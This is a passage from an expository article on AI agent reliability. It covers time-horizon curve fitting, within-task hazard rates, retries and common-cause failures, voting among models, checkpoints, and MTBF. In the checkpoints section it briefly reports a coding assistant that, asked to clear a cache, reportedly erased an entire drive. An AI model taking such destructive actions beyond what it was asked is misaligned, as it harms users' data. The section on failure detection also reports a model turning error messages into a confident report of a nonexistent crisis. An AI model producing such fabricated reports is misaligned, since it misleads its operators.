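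The estimated trend in time horizons is more stable than the estimates for individual models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimates the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new estimates fall within the confidence intervals of the old ones. ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

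The logistic curve also has a flaw that can make an agent's 50% horizon fall when its results improve. When METR changed the Opus 4.6 data so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes succeeded, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so the few that happen make the fitted curve flatter, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon and lowers its 80% horizon.

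### A constant failure rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, assumed that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure:

p(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. This is the series model with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

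Ord judged that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic did, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under this curve, the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%. The difference from 32% was within the margin of error.

The constant-rate curve did not fit the human results. The professionals who attempted METR's tasks succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Ord calculated that a constant failure rate would predict 6.25% at 12 hours, but he halved the success rate with each doubling of length instead of squaring it. Twelve hours is eight half-lives of 1.5 hours, so the correct prediction is about 0.4%. The gap between people and the constant-rate curve was therefore much wider than Ord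 reported.

### A failure rate that can change

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted the Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear out or that fail mostly when new. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The shape parameter k determines how the hazard changes with task length. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. The hazard rises with length if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Doubling the length multiplies the hazard by 2^(k − 1), so when k is 0.6, each doubling lowers it by 24%.

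Hamilton found a shape parameter below 1 for every model and about 0.37 for people, and found no link between this parameter and model size. Better models had a lower hazard at every task length, but their hazard did not fall any faster as tasks got longer.

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard whenever the slope b is 0.69 or less, as it is for GPT-5. The Weibull and logistic curves fit the data about equally well. Each fitted better for seven models, and the logistic did slightly better in an overall comparison. METR also tested a range of curves on task families left out of the fit, and the Weibull predicted about as well as most versions of the logistic. The logistic version with one slope shared by all agents predicted best.

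Hamilton's results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. Ord was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1. A better fit alone would not have been enough, because a two-parameter curve always fits at least as well as a one-parameter curve that it contains. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull to the logistic, considering it more plausible in advance, and called the true 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

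Hamilton puts the shapes for the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9, while Ord describes the models as clustered around 0.6. Ord may have meant all the models, including older ones, but the difference is too large to ignore. At 0.6, the hazard falls by 24% with each doubling of task length, and at 0.9 by only 7%, which is close to Ord's original constant rate.

### The 99% horizon of an agent with a 27-hour horizon

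Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 27 hours, or 1,620 minutes. Its 99% horizon depends on the curve.

If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes, which is ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 1.45%, of 27 hours. A logistic curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling gives about 8 minutes, because the 99% horizon is ln(0.99/0.01)/0.6, or 7.66, doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 1.4 minutes, which is 0.0145^(1/0.6), or 0.086%, of 27 hours.

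| Curve | Success on a 1-hour task | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Success on a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 97% | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 25% |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 96% | 7.7 hours | 15 minutes | 1.1 minutes | 27% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 95% | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 33 seconds | 35% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 91% | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 2 seconds | 35% |

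The slopes and shapes in the table are assumptions based on older models, not measurements of an agent with a 27-hour horizon, and small changes in them have a large effect on the 99% horizon. Raising the logistic slope from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthens it from 2.8 minutes to 17. Raising the Weibull shape from 0.6 to 0.9, the two ends of Hamilton's range, makes it ten times longer. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's, but with the assumptions above it is about a sixth.

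A curve with a falling hazard predicts more failures on short tasks and fewer on long tasks than a constant rate does. For one-hour tasks, the predicted failure rate is 2.5% in the top row and 9% in the bottom row.

Tests on short tasks would be more useful for showing which row is right than more data near the 50% horizon, where all the curves pass through the same point. But Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. METR had 228, and gives a shortage of suitable tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon.

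Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They found that difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Three of the four 99% horizons in the table fall within that range. If an agent succeeds almost equally often on 8-minute and 23-minute tasks, a tiny error in its measured success rate can move its 99% horizon from one length to the other.

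Some high-reliability horizons may not exist. METR tried multiplying its logistic curve by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least one run in 200 however short the task, and this version fitted about as well as the original. With a slope of 0.6, it gives a 99% horizon of less than 4 minutes. It gives no 99.9% horizon, because the success rate never exceeds 99.5%.

If horizons at every success rate keep doubling every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach 27 hours in about 22 months under a constant failure rate, 28 months under the logistic curve and 37 months under the Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6.

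### Whether agents become less likely to fail as they go on

Hamilton read a shape below 1 as a sign that agents do better the longer they work, rather than accumulating errors. If so, a company should worry most about the start of a run and could trust an agent more after some hours of work. Hamilton also thought the lower shape for people might mean that they are better at correcting their errors.

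METR's data cannot show how the failure rate changes during a run, because they record only whether each run passed or failed at the end. The success rates at one hour and at ten hours come from different tasks, and the data don't record how many runs on the ten-hour tasks were still on course after the first hour. Hamilton acknowledged that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data.

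A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that half the tasks at every length are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 1 per hour. An evaluator who can't tell the easy tasks from the hard ones sees only the overall columns.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success | Overall hazard per hour |
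|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 2 hours | 82% | 14% | 48% | 0.23 |
| 3 hours | 74% | 5% | 40% | 0.16 |
| 5 hours | 61% | 1% | 31% | 0.11 |

The overall hazard falls by four fifths, though no task becomes less risky as the agent works on it. It falls because hard tasks make up a shrinking share of the successes, from 29% at one hour to 1% at five hours, so the overall hazard ends up close to that of the easy tasks. A Weibull curve through the one-hour and three-hour results would have a shape parameter of 0.65, well inside the range Hamilton reported for agents.

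In 1963, the statistician Frank Proschan used this argument to explain failures of the air-conditioning systems in a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When the data from all the planes were pooled, the systems seemed less likely to fail the longer they had run since their last repair. Each plane's failures fitted a constant rate, but the rate differed between planes.

Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, where he wrote that tasks may differ in how risky they are per minute. The 2026 essay does not discuss it. Ord also noted that METR's curve for people combines the results of individuals with different abilities. Mixing people as well as tasks could make the shape lower for people than for agents, even if people were no better at correcting mistakes.

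*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this argument. A mixture of constant hazards can exactly reproduce any logistic curve of METR's kind with a slope of 0.69 or less. The slope is that low whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon. Zhao also shows that the hazard could rise throughout every task and still give the same overall curve, if the tasks' hazards followed the same pattern over time with a suitable spread of levels. The same is true of a Weibull curve with a shape parameter below 1. Testing more tasks would make the estimated curve more precise, but it couldn't show which explanation is right.

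### What repeated runs reveal

Repeated runs show that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how often an agent solves them. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of solving each task near its horizon, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of those tasks. In METR's results, GPT-5 solved about a third of them in every run, about a third in no run, and the rest in some runs but not others.

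The same split gives a rough test of whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length squares its success probability. That square is also the chance that two runs of the original task both succeed, so average pass^2 at one length should equal the single-run success rate at twice that length. In the table of easy and hard tasks, pass^2 at one hour is the average of 0.90² and 0.37², or 48%, the same as the success rate at two hours.

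If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on each of the mixed tasks, its pass^2 was 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.25), or 42%. Its success rate on tasks twice as long would then be 42% if the hazard within each task were constant, and 45% if the hazard fell with a shape of 0.6. METR's fitted curve for GPT-5 gives 36%. Once differences between tasks are taken into account, success therefore falls slightly faster than a constant hazard would predict, which is the opposite of Hamilton's reading.

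This calculation uses rounded thirds from one model and a narrow range of task lengths, so it is only suggestive. Zhao applied the same idea to METR's full records, which cover 33 models in the older data set and 20 in the newer one. No model's 95% interval was entirely within the range for a falling hazard in any of the main analyses.

The evidence that the hazard rises within tasks is less consistent. Runs launched together may share a fault, which would make their results agree too often and make the hazard seem to rise. Zhao therefore compared runs from separate batches. In the older data, the interval included only values that indicate a rising hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer data, this was true for only three of the five models that Zhao could test this way. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of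 the ten strongest models in the newer data showed a clear rise.

Other researchers have reached similar results. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose work Zhao cites, used METR's data to find the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs. If each task had a constant hazard, four runs would carry the same risk as one run on a task four times as long, so this horizon would be a quarter of the ordinary one. If the hazard fell with a shape of 0.6, it would be about a tenth. The measured horizon averaged about 1/2.35 of the ordinary one, which corresponds to a shape of about 1.6. An anonymous paper submitted to a 2027 conference also found shapes above 1 after correcting for differences between tasks.

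### Whether a long task starts like a short one

All these comparisons assume that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. If long tasks are harder from the start, success will fall quickly with length even when the hazard within each run is constant. This may well be true of large projects, because the agent has more files to read and more requirements to remember before it changes anything.

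Zhao tested the assumption on chains of simple sums, where each answer fed into the next. Each 48-step problem began with the same 24 steps as a 24-step problem. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, and in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. In a similar test of gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer problem.

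For both models, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. For Qwen3-8B, the extra input was only 144 tokens. The assumption therefore failed on a task designed to satisfy it, and it failed in a way that makes a constant hazard look like a rising one. This weakens the evidence for rising hazards in METR's data, but it doesn't support the claim that hazards fall, since correcting for the effect might only bring the estimates back to a constant rate.

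Zhao also recorded the step at which each run first went wrong, so we can test whether the failure rate changes during a task without comparing tasks of different lengths. In the original 48-step experiment, Qwen3-8B completed all the steps about 50 percentage points less often than it would have if each problem's hazard had stayed constant after step 24. For at least some of the problems, the risk was therefore concentrated in the second half. This is direct evidence about when runs fail, but it comes from two small open models doing arithmetic, not from agents using tools.

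### Recording when runs fail

To find out whether an agent's hazard changes during its work, an evaluator has to record when each run goes wrong. Even then, pooling the runs can make a constant hazard appear to fall. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving each hour of an easy task and a 37% chance of surviving each hour of a hard one. When two-hour tasks of both kinds are pooled, 64% of runs would still be on course after one hour, and 75% of those would survive the second.

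The evaluator can avoid this error by repeating each task and checking every run at a fixed halfway point. If the hazard is constant within each task, the average pass^2 at the halfway point equals the success rate at the end. A final rate above that average means the second half is less risky than the first, and a rate below it means the second half is riskier.

Suppose the company picks 50 long bugs, runs its agent ten times on each and checks each run halfway through the work, measured by the time a person would need. On average, 70% of runs are on course at the check, pass^2 at the check is 58%, and 47% of runs succeed in the end. A constant hazard would give a final success rate of 58%, so the actual rate is 11 points lower. If this difference varies between bugs with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the second half is very probably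 riskier. The two halves look about equally risky if the 70% is compared only with the 67% of on-course runs that finished successfully.

The halfway check has to measure whether the work is correct, and it shouldn't count a mistake that the agent later repairs. For the bug-fixing agent, a reviewer might check whether it has found the true cause of the bug. Such checks are harder to write than a final test, but an evaluator who already repeats runs can add them without running the agent again if the logs are detailed enough.

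An agent may fail more often late in a job because the later work is harder or because the agent has been running longer. To tell which, the company can give the second half of each job to a fresh agent, starting from a correct halfway state. When Zhao did this with the arithmetic problems, the failure rate on steps 25 to 48 dropped to between 1.4% and 4.6% per six steps, about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short problem. If the bug-fixing agent improves similarly, the later work isn't much harder, and the company should split long jobs wherever it can verify the result so far.

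## What retries, checks and voting add

A company that splits a long job into parts and checks each one can repeat only the parts that went wrong. Engineers call spare components, repeated attempts and votes between copies "redundancy", and they estimate how much it will improve reliability before they build it. The estimate depends on how often the copies fail together, and repeated runs of an agent fail together far more often than well-separated sensors or valves.

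### Retries and common causes

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks in a single try. A perfect checker rejects every wrong result, and the agent then starts again from scratch, for up to three tries in total. If the tries are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%, so the agent succeeds 99.2% of the time.

An error in the instructions, a missing tool or a gap in the model's knowledge can make every attempt fail. Engineers call failures with a shared cause common-cause failures. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes the beta-factor model. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and it may still be the most widely used model of such failures. It assumes that a share β of failures have a cause that disables every copy of a component at once, and that the rest affect each copy separately.

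For an agent with failure probability q, a share βq of tasks then fails on every try. On the remaining tasks, each try fails independently with probability

i = (1 − β)q / (1 − βq),

so the chance that all k tries fail is

βq + (1 − βq) × iᵏ.

With q = 0.2 and β = 0.5, shared causes make every try fail on 10% of tasks, and i is 1/9. All three tries fail with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or 10.1%, so the success rate is about 90%, instead of the 99.2% expected if failures were independent.

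| Tries | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 94.7% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 89.9% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 98.0% | 90.0% |

For hardware, Rausand and Lundteigen give typical β values of 0.5% to 5% for the logic units of safety systems and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. β can be much higher for agents. Judging by the Thinkingbox tasks each model never passed, it is about 26% for GPT-5.4 and 62% for Claude Opus 5. With a perfect checker and 20 tries, GPT-5.4 would complete 91% of the tasks and Opus 5 only 79%.

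To lower β, engineers look for what the copies share, such as design, software, procedures or location. Retries usually share the model, instructions, harness and tools, and changing any of these may help more than another identical try. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that MiniMax M3 fixed about twice as many bugs in one harness as in another. Some of its failures would therefore probably recur on every retry in the worse harness but not in the better one.

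### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, and the checker accepts 95% of good results and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 results, it accepts 57 of the 60 good ones and 4 of the 40 bad ones, so 57 of the 61 accepted results, or 93%, are right. Each retry after a rejection has the same odds, so retries leave fewer tasks without a result but don't make the accepted results more accurate.

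Only a better checker can raise the share of accepted results that are right. If the checker accepted 1% of bad results instead of 10%, that share would be 99.3%. Even if the stricter checker threw away 30% of the good results, the share would be 99.1%, and retries would replace most of the good work it discarded. A checker should therefore be strict when retries are cheap.

Tasks that the agent can never do make the problem worse. The agent above is agent A from the earlier example, whereas agent B always fails on the same 40% of tasks. Both use the original checker, which evaluates each new result independently.

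| Tries allowed | A: accepted results that are right | A: tasks with no result | B: accepted results that are right | B: tasks with no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 39% | 93% | 39% |
| 3 | 93% | 6% | 85% | 29% |
| 10 | 93% | under 0.1% | 70% | 14% |
| No limit | 93% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

Nearly all of Agent B's possible tasks leave the queue after one try, but the impossible ones stay, and each further try gives a wrong result another 10% chance of being accepted. With no limit on tries, the checker eventually accepts a wrong result for every impossible task. A company should set a low limit and pass the remaining tasks to a person. It should also report the accuracy of accepted results separately for each try, because a drop from one try to the next suggests that some tasks are impossible.

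### Two out of three

When nobody can check an answer, a company can run the agent three times and take the answer that at least two runs agree on. All three runs are right with probability p³. Exactly two are right with probability 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the wrong one. The vote is therefore right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

Voting raises an 80% success rate to 89.6% and a 60% rate to 64.8%, but it lowers a 40% rate to 35.2%. The formula assumes that wrong runs agree. If they disagree, no answer gets a majority, and the company can run the agent again.

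Voting gains much less than a perfect checker, which would raise 80% to 99.2%, because one success is not enough to win the vote. Common causes of failure also reduce the gain. With β = 0.5, voting raises 80% only to 87%.

Rausand and Lundteigen compare two safety systems made from identical sensors. One works if either of its two sensors works, and the other needs two out of three. Their average probabilities of failure on demand are approximately

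one out of two: [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2

two out of three: [(1 − β)λτ]² + βλτ/2,

where λ is the rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ is the time between tests. The last term is the same in both because the model assumes that a common cause disables every sensor, whatever the voting rule. If λτ is 0.01 and β is 5%, a single sensor has a failure probability of 0.5%, and the two systems have 0.028% and 0.034%. The common-cause term alone is 0.025%, so even when only one failure in 20 has a shared cause, those failures account for most of the remaining risk.

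### Programs that fail together

In N-version programming, separately written versions of a program vote. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran each of the 27 finished programs on the same million random inputs.

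Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs. Given their individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. Students who had never met made the same mistakes, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

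Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original claim was fairly narrow. They wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that voting might still improve reliability, though by less than it would if the versions failed independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents built from 23 models and five harnesses, using three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs good enough to test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 pairs among them, both programs failed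 on exactly the same inputs. Many had used the circle that passes through three points where the specification needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the harness did not prevent this.

Voting still helped. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures per group, compared with 387 for a single program. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the single programs would have averaged 173. Voting protects well against one unusually bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs make.

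### Shared errors between language models

A panel of different models seems more independent than repeated runs of one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of questions. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. The models, such as GPT-4o,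 are also no longer current.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on questions with more definite answers. A vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. Part of the loss came from giving weak models an equal vote, and the rest came from models agreeing on the wrong answer. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so the two-out-of-three formula's assumption that wrong answers agree is close to true here.

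*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the errors of three models on forecasting questions. But even excellent forecasters would make correlated errors. If three of them sensibly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by the same amount.

Companies often choose a checker from a different developer so that it won't share the agent's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this idea on 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

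p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In one of their tests, which read each model's verdict from its internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the verdict. The formula shows why lowering the correlation can have so little effect on shared errors. If both models accept 10% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts shared errors from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and halving one model's error rate cuts them to 2.9%. A checker's accuracy therefore matters more than who developed it, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to share more errors.

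Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The evaluator asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a lower limit on shared errors.

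*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) points out that voting, or any other method that picks one of the models' answers, can't be right when all the models are wrong. On a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of problems, about twice the share predicted from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 problems, and better models have since been released, but the limit applies to any group of models.

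### A million steps without an error

Redundancy works better on small parts than on a whole job. Suppose a job has ten stages, each with a 90% chance of success. An agent that gets three independent tries at the whole job, with a perfect check at the end of each, succeeds 72% of the time. If it instead gets up to three tries at each stage, with a perfect check after each try, it succeeds 99% of the time.

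*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to every move of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered a single move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then used the new position in the prompt for the next move. It completed the puzzle without an error.

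If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets k votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the whole task is this per-step chance raised to the power of the number of steps, as in the series model. The table shows the lead needed for a 95% chance of completing the 20-disk puzzle.

| Success rate of one answer | Lead needed | Average votes per step |
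|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 3 |
| 99% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 60% | 42 | 210 |

Each extra vote of lead multiplies the error rate per step by about (1 − p)/p, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, a task of a billion steps needs a lead of 6 instead of 4. Voting on large blocks of steps doesn't scale this well. At the same accuracy, a block of 1,000 steps is entirely correct only about once in 23,000 tries, so the voters would almost never produce the right answer.

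Most tasks do not meet the conditions that made this possible. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide how to divide the task. Every step was small and depended only on the current position, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. A bug-fixing agent has to work out its own steps, and two good patches seldom match word for word. The result is strong evidence that voting can control random slips over a very long task, but it isn't evidence about planning.

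Voting also requires the right answer to be the most common one at every step. If the model is right only 40% of the time at one step, voting until one answer leads by 3 votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of 8 gives it only 4% of the time. One such step is enough to make a long task fail. Even in this uniform puzzle, the first two answers to a step were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

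### Checkpoints and actions that can't be repeated

A checkpoint is a saved state from which an agent can resume after a failure. Suppose again that each stage of a job succeeds 90% of the time and a reliable check follows it. An agent that starts over after every failure makes an average of 19 stage attempts to finish a ten-stage job, compared with 11 if it resumes from the last checkpoint. For a 50-stage job, the averages are about 1,930 attempts when starting over and 56 when resuming.

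Resuming also carries forward any errors in the saved state. If the agent has misdiagnosed a bug by the third checkpoint, every try from that checkpoint starts with the same misdiagnosis, which becomes a common cause of failure. The company should check the work before saving it, keep earlier checkpoints, and return to one of them if several tries from the latest one fail.

Retries are dangerous when an action affects the outside world. Temporal, a company that sells software for resuming interrupted workflows, describes a tool call that succeeds but whose confirmation never arrives. A refund agent may then pay the customer again. The usual protection is to give each refund a unique number, so that the payment service recognises and ignores a repeated request. If the service can't do this, the agent has to check whether the first payment went through before trying again.

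Retrying cannot undo some actions. Temporal cites an incident from late 2025 in which a developer asked Google's coding assistant Antigravity to clear a project's cache and it reportedly erased an entire drive. Temporal uses this to argue for checkpoints, which save a record of the agent's progress, but that record would not have restored the files. Avoiding the loss would have required a separate backup or a rule that blocked the agent from deleting anything outside the project.

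Redundancy can increase this kind of harm. If each run has a 1% chance of doing permanent damage, three runs that all act on the real system have about a 3% chance of doing so. A company that wants to compare three runs should have each one work in a separate copy of the system, then carry out the winning proposal once on the real system.

### Estimating correlation from repeated runs

A company can use the repeated runs it does for pass^k to estimate what retries will add. In the earlier test of 20 bugs, the bug-fixing agent failed in 34% of the 200 runs and never fixed four of the bugs.

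A single run fails 34% of the time, so if failures were independent, two runs on the same bug would both fail 11.6% of the time (0.34²). Averaged over all pairs of runs, the actual figure is 24.9%, more than twice as high. So after one failure, the next try fails 73% of the time (0.249/0.34).

The between-task variance B and within-task variance W from the calculation of Milletarì and Kundu give the same information as a correlation between two tries at the same task:

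ρ = B / (B + W).

For the 20 bugs, B is 0.141 and W is 0.091, so ρ is 0.61. The company can estimate β as the share of failures that come from bugs the agent never fixed, which is 40 out of 68, or 59%.

| Method | Success with three tries and a perfect checker |
|---|---|
| Assuming independent tries | 96% |
| Beta-factor model, β = 0.59 | 80% |
| Measured pass@3 | 78% |

The company should use the measured pass@k whenever it has at least k runs per task. The beta-factor model is slightly too optimistic here because it treats all the fixable bugs as equally hard. It is mainly useful for predicting the effect of more tries than the company has run.

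The correlation between tries isn't enough to predict how much retries will help. Suppose one agent always fails on 10% of tasks and succeeds 89% of the time on the rest. Another always succeeds on 64% of tasks and succeeds 44% of the time on the rest. Both have an 80% success rate and a correlation of 0.44 between tries. But with ten tries and a perfect checker, the first agent's success rate rises to 90% and the second's to 99.9%.

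The success rate after many retries therefore depends on how many tasks are truly impossible for the agent, and ten runs are too few to determine that. An agent with a 10% chance of fixing a bug will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. Before giving up on the four unfixed bugs, the company could run each of them another 20 or 30 times, which costs far less than repeating the whole test.

The same runs can help the company choose a backup agent. Even with unlimited retries, the current agent can be expected to fix at most about 16 of the 20 bugs. A weaker agent that fixes one of the other four would raise that limit to 17, so the company should test candidates on those four bugs before comparing their averages. It should also test its checker on the current agent's failed patches, because a checker that rejects 90% of randomly broken code may accept far more than 10% of the mistakes this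 agent tends to make.

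## Mean time between failures, and whether repairs lengthen it

A company that keeps an agent in service for months can also repair the agent itself by changing its prompt, harness or model. Engineers describe a repairable system by its mean time between failures (MTBF), the average operating time from one failure to the next, and use reliability growth models to predict how much repairs will lengthen it. An operator can measure an agent's MTBF if a few conditions hold. Growth models are much riskier to use on agents, because a change that removes one kind of failure can add another.

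### What an MTBF requires

MTBF suits a service that runs continuously, such as the agent that watches a company's servers, better than it suits the bug-fixing agent, which works on request. Khanal and colleagues use the term for agents but replace time with the length of the task, so their version measures how big a job an agent can finish.

Someone also has to notice the failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner by chat. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that every automatic check missed. They went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and about 70% were discovered by a person reading the output. In one case, error messages got into a cache that a language model was meant to summarise, and the model turned them into a confident report on a "Hugging Face platform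 crisis" that never happened.

Dividing the eight weeks by 22 failures gives an MTBF of about 61 hours, but this is too high. Wu left out crashes that were immediately obvious and couldn't count failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. The figure also covers 40 jobs at once, so it can't be compared with the MTBF of a single agent.

The operator must also know what state a repair leaves the agent in. If each repair leaves it as good as new, the past intervals between failures are a fair guide to the next one. Engineers call a repair "as bad as old" if it restores service but leaves the system as worn as it was just before the failure. If an agent runs for 200 hours before its first failure, then 100 hours, then 50, the average interval is 117 hours, but the next one will probably be much shorter.

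### MTBF and availability over four weeks

Availability is the share of time that a service works. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that availability that changes with time needs a richer model than a failure probability per request. The simplest such model has two quantities:

MTBF = operating time / number of failures

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean downtime).

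Suppose the server-watching agent is in service for four weeks, or 672 hours, and stops detecting attacks six times. The company takes an average of 11 hours to notice each failure and 1 hour to repair the agent. Total downtime is 72 hours, which leaves 600 hours of operation, so the MTBF is 100 hours and the availability is 89%.

| Case | MTBF | Mean downtime | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as described | 100 hours | 12 hours | 89.3% |
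| Same agent, counting downtime only from the alarm | 111 hours | 1 hour | 99.1% |
| Failures half as frequent | 200 hours | 12 hours | 94.3% |
| Failures noticed after 1 hour instead of 11 | 100 hours | 2 hours | 98.0% |

This company would benefit more from noticing failures sooner than from having half as many. It could plant a harmless test attack every two hours, which would reveal a failure after about an hour on average. Wu's experience suggests that slow detection is a common problem, since silent failures typically took 10 to 100 times as long to find as to fix.

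The 99.1% in the table comes from the common mistake of counting downtime from when someone reports a failure instead of when it begins. The hours in which the agent had failed unnoticed then count as good service and lengthen the MTBF.

Six failures give only a rough estimate. If the hazard is constant, the 95% interval for this MTBF runs from about 46 to 272 hours. If the true value is 100 hours, the agent has a 19% chance of running for a week without a failure.

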